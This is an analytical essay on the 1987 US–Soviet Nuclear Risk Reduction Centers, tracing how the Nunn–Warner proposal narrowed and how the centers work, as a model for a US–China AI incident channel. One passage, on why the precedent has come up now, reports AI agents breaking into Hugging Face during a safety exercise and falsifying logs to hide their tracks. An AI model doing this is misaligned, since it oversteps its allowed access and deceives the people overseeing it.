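# The 1987 Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a template for a standing US–China AI risk channel

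## What the centers are and why they are cited for AI

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) are two government offices, one in Washington and one in Moscow, that exchange messages about nuclear forces at any hour. US Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement to create them on September 15, 1987, and the Washington office formally began operating in April 1988. The idea came from a working group led by US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who wanted to keep an accident or a misreading from starting a nuclear war.

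The Washington office belongs to the State Department. According to the U.S. Department of State's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), diplomats, civil servants and technicians keep watch there around the clock. They translate incoming messages and forward them to the US agencies that need them. Its counterpart is in the Russian (formerly Soviet) Ministry of Defense.

The two offices mostly exchange routine messages, which announce missile launches and inspections or report bomber flights and the destruction of old launchers. The US office has since added more than 50 other foreign partners and subjects well beyond nuclear weapons, and in 2021 the US government renamed it the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The original link between Washington and Moscow is the relevant precedent for a channel between two rivals.

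### Notifications and the danger they address

A notification is a message in an agreed format that reports a specified event or fact, usually because a treaty requires it. The two governments agree beforehand which events require a notification, what it must contain and how early it must be sent. For example, under a 1989 agreement, each country had to give the other at least 14 days' notice of any major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers. Officers who saw many bombers taking off could then check what they saw against the notification instead of having to guess the reason.

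Settling the format in advance also lets duty officers handle notifications. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes notifications as in effect preauthorized, so no senior official has to step in each time. Governments make the political decision to share a given kind of information once, in the negotiation, and a duty officer can then carry it out hundreds of times. The centers can also carry ad hoc messages, which governments send at their own discretion and no treaty requires, but these are rare.

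The underlying danger is inadvertent escalation, in which an accident, misreading or miscalculation moves two sides toward a war that neither intends. Two famous cases occurred in the autumn of 1983. On September 26 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five missile launches from the United States, and one colonel, Stanislav Petrov, decided against escalating the alert. In November NATO held a nuclear exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet Union misinterpreted NATO's communications as signs of readiness for a real strike and raised the readiness of its own forces.

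Notifications are better suited to a case like Able Archer than to the false alarm. Able Archer was a planned event, so it could be announced in advance, although notice only helps if the recipient believes it. In the false alarm, the Americans had launched nothing and so had nothing to report beforehand. A regular flow of launch notices might have made a surprise report of five missiles look odder to the officers who received it. Beyond that, the Soviet side could at best have asked, and the American side answered, in the few minutes available.

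The centers also do not address deliberate threats, which do not come from misunderstanding and will not stop because the government making them has more information. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede this about Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine. They claim only that real threats stand out more clearly if each side can recognize the other's ordinary activity as ordinary.

### Confidence-building, prevention and management

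Advance notice of a launch or an exercise is a confidence-building measure, an agreed practice that makes each side's conduct easier to predict without limiting its weapons. For example, the 1988 US–Soviet agreement on ballistic missile launches required only that each country announce its launches in advance, and set no limit on their number.

China has some experience with such measures. In 1996 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to exchange data on armed forces and border guards every year and to limit military exercises. A second agreement in 1997 cut the forces stationed within 100 kilometers of the border and provided for four inspections a year to verify the cuts. Russia sends its notifications under both agreements through the same Ministry of Defense office that corresponds with Washington. China is therefore familiar with scheduled military notifications,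 at least with a friendly neighbor, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov could not establish whether it has a comparable office.

The underlying theory is that predictable rivals are safer. Gottemoeller and Zhukov consider this a reasonable bet but admit that it does not always hold. A state that thinks it is weaker than its rival may believe, perhaps correctly, that disclosure gives that rival a list of targets.

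A channel can be used for crisis prevention, which means removing misunderstandings before a confrontation starts, as when one side sends a launch notice the day before a test. It can also be used for crisis management, which means handling a confrontation already under way, as when two presidents exchange messages while their forces are on alert. The 1987 agreement gave the centers mainly the job of prevention, which was less than the senators had asked for.

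Chinese officials also put crisis prevention ahead of "crisis control" in a paper for a 2023 meeting on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov take this as a sign that a center might suit Beijing. That reading is generous, because in the same passage the officials accuse unnamed parties of hypocrisy for stirring up confrontation while calling for lower nuclear risks. This suggests that by prevention they meant a change in the other side's behavior at least as much as an exchange of messages. A US proposal for a center and a Chinese call for prevention could therefore have different aims.

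### How a center differs from a hotline

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between their heads of government, long before they had the centers. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) was meant to reduce the danger that an accident, a miscalculation or a surprise attack would set off a nuclear war. The link carried text, first by teletype, and was not the red telephone of popular accounts. Under the *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984), the two governments added facsimile machines so that leaders could exchange messages faster and send maps and charts.

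Both links have to work at all hours. Otherwise they have little in common.

| | Hotline | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers |
|---|---|---|
| Who communicates | Heads of government | Officials on watch |
| How often | In emergencies | Routinely, with a test of the line every two hours |
| About what | The crisis at hand | Events and data that agreements specify, with an occasional ad hoc message |
| What happens on arrival | The receiving government must deliver the message promptly to its leader | Duty officers translate the message and pass it to the agencies concerned |

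The row on frequency matters most. According to *Hotline*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the hotline's planners wanted it reserved for events moving too fast for normal consultation, so that other business would not degrade its effectiveness. A center depends on daily traffic, which keeps its staff familiar with the formats and equipment and helps them notice quickly when something has broken.

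A notification between duty officers also carries less political weight than a hotline message. A leader who uses a hotline signals that the matter is grave and needs a decision from the other leader, which is a reason to hesitate and can delay the message. Duty officers can report something minor, or something that will probably turn out to be nothing, without putting anyone's standing at stake. However, they cannot negotiate or make promises, and if a message describes an emergency, the response depends on how fast they pass it to their superiors.

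### The treaties behind the traffic

Most of the messages sent through the NRRCs arose under arms treaties, three of which recur throughout the centers' history. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited long-range nuclear weapons, the missiles and bombers each country could use to strike the other's homeland and the warheads they carried. New START, in force from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, set lower limits on deployed long-range weapons.

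Each treaty required reporting, because a government is unlikely to accept a limit on its own missiles unless it can track what happens to the other side's. Washington and Moscow were already negotiating over missiles when they negotiated the centers, and they signed the INF Treaty less than three months after the NRRC agreement. The centers had a heavy flow of compulsory messages within their first year.

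### Why the precedent has come up now

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced it in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House used nearly the same words in a fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), but wrote "SI," for super intelligence, where the Chinese version has "AI." Each government described the channel in one sentence, and neither said which agency would run its end, whether anyone would be on duty at night, or which incidents would call for a message.

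In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an American audience that the channel is meant to let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The channel's staffing and triggers remain open.

The US and Chinese governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024. Xiao (2026) complains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that they then let more than two years pass without another, while incidents involving the most advanced systems multiplied. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), officials revived the idea of an emergency channel in the spring of 2026 because both governments were alarmed by Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that was unusually good at breaking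 into computer systems.

AI, like nuclear weapons, carries a risk of inadvertent escalation. If an AI agent, a program that takes actions on its own, broke into computers in another country without any government's order, the people defending those computers could not easily tell this from a state attack. Agents have already carried out such an unordered break-in, though within one country. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their tracks by falsifying logs. If the platform had been Chinese, officials in Washington would have needed to explain the incident quickly to someone in Beijing who could understand the explanation.

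Press coverage has mostly compared the channel to a hotline. The Los Angeles Times wrote of a red phone, and the headline of ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likened the channel to a nuclear hotline. Some researchers prefer the risk reduction center as a model. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, suggest an "AI Risk Reduction Center" and want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep it working. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, start instead from the regular talks that the US and Chinese militaries hold on safety at sea.

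An AI hotline would need little more than equipment, a few people to watch it and two leaders willing to answer, while a standing AI center would need trained staff and a steady supply of things to report. No treaty between the United States and China obliges either to report anything about AI. The reports would also differ from nuclear notifications, which mostly describe what a government's own forces are about to do or have just done. An AI incident is by nature unplanned, and it may begin inside a private company whose government learns of it late.

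The centers' value is hard to prove. Rose Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe that the centers have reduced the risk of war by misunderstanding. Gottemoeller is not a detached judge, since she was the chief US negotiator of New START, which relied on the centers. But she and Zhukov grant that thousands of notifications do not in themselves show that any danger fell, and that little public evidence connects the centers to the absence of a nuclear accident between the two countries. They propose a more modest test of whether someone picks up the message and whether it reaches the right agencies quickly.

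An AI channel could be judged by the same tests. The centers may have passed them because officers were always on duty, because the message formats left little to argue about, or because treaties kept the line in regular use for decades. How much of the model could work between Washington and Beijing depends on which of these features made the centers work and whether an AI channel can have them.

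## How the Nunn–Warner proposal was narrowed into the 1987 agreement

The idea for the centers grew out of concern about nuclear attacks by third parties. In March 1981 Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, wrote to General Richard Ellis, head of the Strategic Air Command, which operated the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Nunn asked whether a nuclear attack by another country or a terrorist group could set off a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and whether either of them could identify the attacker.

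Nunn described the results to the Senate in May 1982, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Excerpt from Senate Debate of S. 2248, DOD Authorization for FY 83* (1982). Ellis's study group had found that both countries would need to improve their warning systems dramatically to deal with a third party's bomb, which might not arrive by missile or aircraft. Nunn complained that arms control policy focused almost exclusively on numbers of launchers and warheads and on a deliberate surprise attack. He expected more than 20 countries to be industrially capable of building nuclear weapons by the end of the decade. He thought none of the popular remedies, such as a freeze on nuclear weapons, would reduce the chance of one of those countries triggering a war.

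Nunn and two other senators, Virginia Republican John Warner and Washington State Democrat Henry Jackson, proposed amending a defense bill to require the Defense Department to study several ways of containing a nuclear crisis. One was a multinational military "crisis control center" that would monitor and contain nuclear weapons used by third parties or terrorists. The others included a better hotline, a forum for US and Soviet officials to share information about such weapons, and measures to give each country more warning of an attack. The Senate adopted the amendment after a short exchange.

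Researchers were already working on similar designs. *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*, a Stanford study, describes William Perry's design for two jointly staffed stations in Washington and Moscow. At Harvard, William Ury and Richard Smoke recommended a "crisis control system" in their report *Beyond the Hotline*. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Study Group At Law School Drafts Plan To Deter War*, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had commissioned the report in 1982. Another part of the government later turned the idea down.

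### The Pentagon's objections

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger sent Congress his department's study in April 1983. He proposed four other measures:

- facsimile machines for the hotline;
- a direct link between the two militaries;
- faster data links between each government and its embassy in the other's capital;
- an agreement among the world's nations to consult after a nuclear incident involving terrorists.

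President Reagan accepted all four the following month. The Soviet government agreed to the hotline upgrade in 1984 but was unenthusiastic about the military link and the embassy links.

The center was not among the four. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984), the department considered a multinational center in a neutral country infeasible and a US–Soviet center premature. It did not rule out a center later, because experience with the military link might show how to reduce a center's risks to an acceptable level. But the Soviets did not want the link, so that experience was unlikely to come soon.

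The department feared that Soviet officials could use a center to spy or plant false information. It also thought a center might become a "cumbersome, extra layer" between leaders and their decisions in an emergency, when they most needed to act fast. Finally, it feared that a center would automatically open every crisis to discussion with Moscow, including crises that Soviet involvement would make worse.

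Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon answered these objections three years later in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1986), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Stimson Center has since drawn attention to the report again as a possible model for other pairs of nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China. Blechman and Krepon granted that a center might help the Soviets gather intelligence and spread disinformation, and that it might send confusing signals about Soviet intentions. They replied generally that these risks came with any dealings with the Soviet Union and that professional officials could manage them. This reply is weak because a new center could increase these risks even if it did not create them.

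Their design for the centers answers the objection better. In a crisis, national leaders would keep relying on diplomats and, if necessary, the hotline. The centers would carry technical information between experts, for example after the destruction of a civilian nuclear reactor, to supplement what leaders were telling each other. They would not try to settle disputes. An office with such a limited job would be unlikely to delay a decision, and it would give Moscow no new say in a crisis. It could still confuse leaders if its messages contradicted what they were hearing elsewhere. The fewer subjects a center handles, the less often that can happen, so the Pentagon's objection was also an argument for a narrow mandate.

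### The working group and Resolution 329

Late in 1982, without waiting for the Pentagon, Nunn and Warner set up the Working Group on Nuclear Risk Reduction. Its members included Perry, Blechman, former defense secretary James Schlesinger, retired generals Ellis and Brent Scowcroft, and retired admiral Bobby Inman. This membership made the group hard to dismiss as naive about Soviet espionage.

The group published its report on November 23, 1983. It welcomed the administration's four measures but argued that better equipment was not enough, because controlling a crisis had "crucial political aspects." It believed each government needed people and facilities specifically responsible for preventing a nuclear crisis. The group therefore recommended centers in Washington and Moscow, both open 24 hours a day. Each would have direct links to the other and to its own country's political and military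 authorities. Liaison officers from each country would work at the other country's center, as a first step toward joint crews.

The multinational center of the 1982 amendment had thus become a pair of centers for the two superpowers. Their proposed duties were still broad. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the report wanted the centers to keep a round-the-clock watch on any events that might lead to nuclear incidents. In February 1984 Nunn introduced Senate Resolution 329, which endorsed the proposal and listed five things the centers might do:

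- discuss procedures to follow if a third party used nuclear weapons;
- keep in close contact during a nuclear threat or incident that a third party had caused;
- exchange information, voluntarily, about events that might help terrorists or similar groups acquire nuclear weapons, materials or equipment;
- exchange information about US and Soviet military activities that the other side might misunderstand in a crisis;
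- establish a dialogue about nuclear doctrines, forces and activities.

Three of the five concern third parties, as Nunn's letter to Ellis did. Only the exchange of information about military activities closely resembles the centers' later work.

The working group had avoided choosing an agency to run the US center. Nunn told the Foreign Relations Committee that both diplomats and the military would need to take part, and that the choice would have to be worked out in negotiations within the government and with the Soviets. Senator Claiborne Pell wanted the Secretary of State in charge because the centers might conduct sensitive discussions or even negotiations. The committee agreed, provided that the centers received all the duties in the resolution. The State Department eventually got the US center, but by then the two governments had dropped the duties that Pell had in mind.

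In April 1984 the department wrote to the committee that the four measures already on offer would do much of what the senators wanted, and that the administration would prefer to explore those first. The committee still approved the resolution, which urged Reagan to negotiate but could not compel him to.

### What the autumn of 1983 added to the case

Three dangerous incidents occurred in the weeks before the working group published its report: the Soviet shooting-down of a Korean Air Lines flight on September 1, the false Soviet missile warning later that month, and the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 in November. After reading the transcript of a tense exchange between the US and Soviet foreign ministers about the downed airliner, Anatoly Chernyaev, an official of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in his diary that the world could perish within minutes if either superpower's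 leader had a nervous breakdown.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov call the working group's report prescient because, in their account, it appeared several months before these incidents. The Senate committee dates the report to November 23, after all three. But Nunn's amendment and the creation of the working group came before the incidents, so the senators had seen a danger of accidental war early, although they expected such a war to start with a third party.

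The three incidents probably did less to spur Nunn and Warner to sponsor Resolution 329 than Gottemoeller and Zhukov claim. Americans knew about the airliner, but the Soviet government kept the false alarm secret, and US intelligence agencies did not thoroughly review Soviet fears in this period until 1990. When the Foreign Relations Committee explained in May 1984 why the matter was urgent, it cited regional wars, state-sponsored terrorism and strained relations with Moscow, but none of the three incidents.

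They may have mattered more in Moscow. Chernyaev later became Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's chief foreign policy adviser, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov think Chernyaev's fears in 1983 may have contributed to the Kremlin's later interest in nuclear restraint. This is plausible, but a diary entry by a future adviser cannot show what motivated Gorbachev.

In hindsight, the incidents strengthen the case for centers, but for a different reason than Nunn's. He had worried that a terrorist or a smaller nuclear power would set the superpowers against each other. In the false alarm and in Able Archer, Soviet officers faced possible evidence of an American attack with no third party involved. Advance notice of ordinary military activity helps more with that kind of misreading than joint planning for terrorism does.

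The governments concerned dealt with the airliner separately. The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in November 1985 to set up emergency lines between their air traffic control centers in Anchorage, Tokyo and Khabarovsk, according to the CIA's *US-Soviet Bilateral Exchanges Since the Geneva Summit* (1986). The agreement also specified what each country had to do to help an aircraft in trouble. Like the later centers, these lines connected officials on duty who handled a defined set of events.

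### From Geneva to the signing

At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to have experts study the idea of the centers. The two sides signed the agreement almost two years later, after only six days of meetings. The State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), which includes a short history, lists informal expert meetings in Geneva on May 5–6 and August 25, 1986, and formal negotiations on January 13 and May 3–4, 1987.

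At the first meeting, the US delegation proposed various roles for the centers, and the Soviet delegation said it preferred to listen so that it could study the proposals carefully. The Soviets also tried to link the subject to arms control and persuaded the Americans to put the word "nuclear" in front of "risk reduction centers." When the Americans suggested meeting again in late July, the head of the Soviet delegation, Alexei Obukhov, replied that his superiors would have to decide.

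Soviet commentators had been unsure what the centers were for and suspicious of US motives in proposing them. Blechman and Krepon thought the Kremlin might still accept the idea if Washington eased Soviet fears of misuse and relations improved in other ways. Events went roughly as they had hoped. When Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik in October 1986, they expressed satisfaction with the experts' progress and approved formal negotiations.

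Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle and Robert Linhard, a special assistant to the president, led the US delegation. Perle's department had rejected the centers in 1983 and was the part of the government most opposed to them. Obukhov again led the Soviet side. On May 5, the White House announced that the delegations had reached an agreement and would refer it to the two leaders for final approval (Reagan Library, 1987).

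At the signing on September 15, Reagan called the centers the first new direct channel between Washington and Moscow since the hotline. Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze said he hoped the agreement would be a prelude to cuts in nuclear arsenals, and both men thanked Nunn and Warner (Reagan Library, 1987). The Los Angeles Times called the accord modest in its headline, *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord*.

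### What the agreement kept

| Subject | Working group and Resolution 329 | 1987 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Round-the-clock watch for events that could lead to nuclear incidents | Each government decides how to staff its center; no duty to watch for incidents |
| Nuclear threat or attack by a third party | Procedures discussed in advance and close contact during the incident | No provision |
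| Nuclear terrorism | Voluntary exchange of information on groups that might acquire weapons or materials | No provision |
| Military activities open to misunderstanding | Exchange of information | Notifications of certain ballistic missile launches |
| Doctrine and forces | A continuing dialogue | No provision; officials meet at least once a year to discuss how the centers work |
| Staff | Liaison officers at first, joint crews later | Each government runs its own center |

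When it was signed, the 1987 agreement did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to disclose anything new, because agreements from 1971 and 1972 already required them to notify each other of launches. It gave each government a dedicated office for sending and receiving these notifications. In its history of the agreement, the State Department states that the centers were not meant to have a crisis management role.

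Either side could still send ad hoc messages about subjects the agreement left out, and the two governments could agree to add new kinds of notification. If terrorists stole a warhead, for example, the US center could tell the Soviet center. But US officials would have to decide on the spot whether to send a message and what to put in it, and nobody in Moscow would have rehearsed a response. The senators had wanted the two governments to work out such procedures in advance.

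The 1987 agreement is a good model for reporting a government's own planned activities, but it left out the part of the senators' proposal that most resembles an AI incident. Nunn started from the possibility of an attack by someone neither government could identify, which each might blame on the other. A break-in by an AI agent acting without any government's orders would pose much the same problem.

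### Why the mandate shrank

Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that several American commentators blamed the Reagan administration, suspecting it of cutting back the proposal so that Congress would have less influence over the negotiations. They cite Mitchell Reiss, writing in the journal *Arms Control* in 1989, and Blechman, whose article "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk" appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 1988. Blechman had helped design the larger version, so he knew well what was missing, but he also had a reason to be disappointed.

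The administration was clearly reluctant. The Pentagon rejected the centers in 1983, and the State Department tried to defer them in 1984, well before any American had discussed them with a Soviet delegation at Geneva. The administration's motive is harder to establish. The Pentagon's stated objections concerned spying, disinformation and slow decisions, which would have given it grounds to resist the centers no matter who had proposed them. In a statement on the agreement's first anniversary, held by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House praised its close cooperation with Congress. That praise does not settle the question of motive, because the White House would probably have thanked the two senators publicly even if it had outmaneuvered them.

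Gottemoeller and Zhukov offer a different explanation, based on CIA reports from the time. They write that the US delegation proposed a range of roles, including notifications of military exercises, but the Soviets insisted on keeping the centers strictly to nuclear matters. The CIA's memorandum on the first meeting supports only part of this. It describes Soviet delegates who listened, asked for the word "nuclear" to be added to the name and made no commitments. If they insisted on more than that, they did so later, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov rely on a CIA report of June 1987 for that claim. The word did not originate with the Soviets, since Resolution 329 had already called for "nuclear risk reduction centers" in 1984.

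Even a firm Soviet demand would explain little of the narrowing. It could explain why the agreement left out notifications about conventional exercises, but talks on nuclear doctrine, procedures for a third party's nuclear attack and information about nuclear terrorism are all nuclear matters, so there must have been other reasons for dropping them.

One reason was that each government distrusted the other's officials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* (1987), Pentagon officials feared that the Soviets would use the centers for espionage, while Kremlin officials feared that the Moscow center would be used to extract Soviet secrets. This distrust explains particularly well why the joint crews were dropped. The Los Angeles Times' report on the signing said that the governments had explored joint staffing but discarded it as impractical because the centers would also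 contain sensitive equipment, such as military communications. Only the liaison officers remained from the original plan. Each government was to give designated officers from the other's embassy access to its center.

The same distrust would make it harder to agree on the wider functions. Seriously discussing how to respond to a stolen warhead would reveal something about how each country guards its own warheads, and talks about doctrine would touch on how each would fight. Launch notifications reveal much less, and the two governments had already agreed to exchange them. No participant is on record giving this as the reason for the final list, but this explanation fits what both sides feared better than a quarrel with Congress or a Soviet veto does.

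The centers' supporters had also lowered their expectations before negotiations began. In 1986 Blechman and Krepon proposed separate national staffs and wanted the centers to start as a clearinghouse for information, including notifications that existing agreements required. Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote them as expecting most of the centers' activities to be technical and to take place before a crisis. The National Academies' *Crisis Management in the Nuclear Age*, published in 1987, likewise judged that the centers might be better at avoiding crises than managing them. Gottemoeller and Zhukov conclude that the agreement kept the core of what Nunn and Warner had wanted.

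Blechman and Krepon meant the centers to start as a clearinghouse and gradually take up joint planning for nuclear terrorism. They wanted the American and Soviet foreign and defense ministers to meet every year and set an agenda for the centers. The 1987 agreement instead provides for annual meetings between representatives of the centers, which deal only with how the centers function. The agreement allows new kinds of notification, but it makes nobody responsible for expanding the centers' role.

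Warner still hoped in December 1987 that the centers would grow beyond a clearinghouse. They did not yet exist, three months after the signing. The two governments had not agreed on the technical details of the link, and Moscow had not told Washington where its center would be. US officials had haggled for months over whether the State Department, the Defense Department or the National Security Council should house the American center. The Pentagon already housed other communications links with Moscow, but it resisted housing the center because that would have meant letting Soviet officials in.

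The INF Treaty helped end the delay. The agencies settled on the State Department in late November, as it became clear that the centers would handle much of the information exchanged under the treaty. Warner told the Los Angeles Times that the idea had begun to produce results only when Reagan and the Soviets dropped their hard rhetoric and started negotiating. That December, Colonel General Nikolai Chervov, a Soviet arms control expert, told him that the centers would come to life as soon as the Senate ratified the treaty. The centers opened on April 1, 1988. At first they had only the old launch notifications to send, and the treaty's much larger flow of reports followed later that year.

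## What the agreement requires and how a message passes through a center

The agreement that Shultz and Shevardnadze signed is short, with seven articles and two protocols. The first protocol covers what the centers send, and the second covers their equipment. Friedersdorf (1988), in *Letter Dated 8 March 1988 Addressed to the President of the Conference*, gave the full text to the Conference on Disarmament, an international negotiating forum in Geneva, a few weeks before the centers opened. The seven articles provide as follows:

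- **Article 1:** Each government sets up a national center in its capital, which works on that government's behalf and under its control.
- **Article 2:** The two governments use the centers to send the notifications listed in Protocol I. They can change the list as they reach new agreements.
- **Article 3:** They set up a special facsimile link between the centers, as Protocol II specifies.
- **Article 4:** Each government staffs its center as it sees fit, so that the center can function normally.
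- **Article 5:** Representatives of the centers meet at least once a year to discuss how the centers are functioning.
- **Article 6:** Obligations under other agreements stay as they were.
- **Article 7:** The agreement takes effect on signature and has no expiry date. Either side can end it with 12 months' written notice.

None of these articles requires anyone to be on duty at night. The closest provision, in Protocol II, commits each side to take all possible measures to keep its equipment and the link in continuous operation. Equipment can run unattended, so the round-the-clock watch depends on how each government chooses to staff its center.

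The agreement also sets no deadline for translating, forwarding or answering a message. Where speed mattered, the treaty under which the message was sent set the deadline. Under the INF Treaty, for example, either side could use the centers to ask the other to expose certain missile bases to the requesting side's satellites. According to FAS's *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, a history of the treaty's inspections, the other side then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles and launchers outside. Those six hours included the time needed to translate the request and get an order to the base.

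Article 7 gives the agreement no expiry date, so the centers' legal basis does not lapse when an arms treaty does. A government that wants to leave must wait a year, although nothing in the text could force it to answer messages in the meantime. The agreement also took effect without a Senate vote, and an equivalent agreement with China could too.

### What the centers must send and what they may send

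Protocol I originally listed only the missile launch notifications that the 1971 and 1972 agreements already required. It left the two sides to agree later on the scope and format of the information.

The protocol also lets either side send ad hoc messages "at its own discretion as a display of good will" and to build confidence. This wording limits the purpose of the messages but not their subject, so a warning about a computer failure would fit but a threat would not. It does not oblige the recipient to reply.

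All communications through the centers are confidential unless the two governments agree otherwise, and so are the link's operating procedures. Confidentiality makes it easier to report something embarrassing, but it also makes the centers hard for outsiders to judge, because they depend on officials for information about the messages. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, for example, got their annual message counts from the director of the US center.

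### The link and its upgrades

Protocol II specifies the equipment in much more detail. The two governments had to set up two satellite circuits, one through the international Intelsat network and one through the Soviet Statsionar network, so the link did not depend on either one alone. Each circuit had to carry 4,800 bits per second in both directions at once. That is about 36 kilobytes a minute, which was enough for text and simple graphics. A one-megabyte photograph would have taken almost half an hour.

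A microprocessor encrypted each message by combining it with random data from a 5¼-inch floppy disk. Each government supplied this key material to the other through its embassy. Since the secrecy came from the random data, neither government had to show the other its own ciphers. But the link depended on physical deliveries, which would have become difficult if the two countries had closed their embassies.

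Both centers had to use facsimile machines of the same make and model. The United States sold the Soviet side security devices, spare parts and other equipment. The hotline already used this type of equipment, so both countries had experience maintaining it. Washington and Beijing would probably find it harder today to agree that one should supply the other's security devices.

The operators also had an "orderwire," a typed connection for coordinating transmissions. Its terminals had Cyrillic and Latin keyboards, and a printer recorded every exchange. Operators could use it to sort out a garbled page, but it ran over the same modem and circuits as the facsimile machines, so it was not a backup if the modem or circuits failed.

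The protocol provided for technical experts to meet when necessary to improve the link, and the two governments have replaced its equipment more than once. According to a note in FAS's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the governments agreed to switch from fax to transferring scanned files, and the new system was due to be fully operational in late 1995.

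In October 2013, US Secretary of State John Kerry and Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov signed an amendment to the 1987 agreement. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Sign New Hotline Pact* reports that the amendment replaced encrypted facsimile lines with encrypted digital ones, allowed the centers to use commercial communications channels and removed the language about floppy disks. If the 1995 change went ahead as planned, part of the amendment may have just updated the legal text to match equipment already in use.

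The two governments had prepared the amendment for a summit in Moscow that September. The summit was cancelled, but the foreign ministers signed the amendment a month later at a regional meeting in Indonesia. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Executive Agreements Database* records that it took effect the same day.

According to Time, by 2023 the lines to Russia ran over both satellites and undersea cables, and the US center had two backup facilities. The US center has also modernized its links with other countries. In November 2011, for example, it and its Kazakh counterpart installed a virtual private network, an encrypted connection over the internet.

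### The offices in Washington and Moscow

The US center started with a staff of 17 in a room on the seventh floor of the State Department. Its first director, H. Allen Holmes, was an assistant secretary of state. David Swartz, an experienced diplomat, ran the staff, and Air Force Colonel Harold Kowalski, a senior communications officer, was his deputy. Every shift included communications specialists and Russian-language experts. The center had facsimile machines and four computers, two for sending, one for receiving and one in reserve.

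The center still pairs a director from the State Department with a deputy who is a senior active-duty military officer, traditionally from the Air Force, according to Karson and Koh. This suits the work because the State Department runs the center but many of the messages concern the armed forces' weapons. A military deputy can presumably also find the right person in the Pentagon more easily when a message is unclear.

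Such an office needs few staff. Filling one post at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Keeping one communications specialist and one linguist on every shift therefore takes about nine people, before allowing for leave and sickness. An AI center of similar size would be cheap by government standards, though people with the technical knowledge it needs may be harder to hire.

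The US center has depended on the 1987 agreement and executive decisions rather than a statute of its own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8086* (2026), introduced in March, would establish the center in law and require it to have at least one linguist on duty at all times who can translate both Russian and Mandarin Chinese. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) still listed the bill as a proposal in November.

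The language requirement would fill a gap, because the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* does not list Chinese among the center's working languages, which are English, Russian, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The center has experimented with machine translation in case it needs more languages than it can staff around the clock. That might help with routine forms, but a mistranslated warning about an ongoing incident could cause the kind of misunderstanding that a center is meant to prevent.

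Major General Vladimir Medvedev and his deputy, Colonel Nikolay Shabalin, ran the Soviet center in the Ministry of Defense. In the fall of 1987 the Soviet government also put the center in charge of conducting INF Treaty inspections and escorting American inspectors. In the United States a separate Defense Department body, the On-Site Inspection Agency, did this work, so a message about an inspection had to pass between two departments. Medvedev told the Soviet military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* in 1989 that handling messages and inspections in one center helped carry out the treaty better. He was praising his own organization, but the Soviet arrangement did remove one handover.

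Each government chose which agency would run its center, and the two centers had to share only the communications link and the message formats. A US–China arrangement could therefore work with two quite different agencies, as long as each could reach the people in its own government who needed the information.

Shultz, Shevardnadze and the two senators were among those who opened the Washington center on March 22, 1988, when it exchanged its first message with Moscow. According to the U.S. Department of State, the center sent its first treaty notification on April 6, five days after formal operations began, but received none from the Soviet Union until June 2, the day after the INF Treaty took effect.

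### From the event to the reader

Suppose that in the summer of 1988 a Soviet unit was preparing to move SS-20 missiles, which the INF Treaty banned, from their base to a destruction site. The treaty required the Soviet Union to notify the United States through the centers before the move.

First, someone in the Soviet forces had to tell the Moscow center about the move. Every later step depends on this one, because a center can report only what it knows. This was fairly easy here because the move was planned and the center belonged to the same ministry as the missiles. It is harder after an accident, when the people closest to the event may not yet understand it or may want to hide it.

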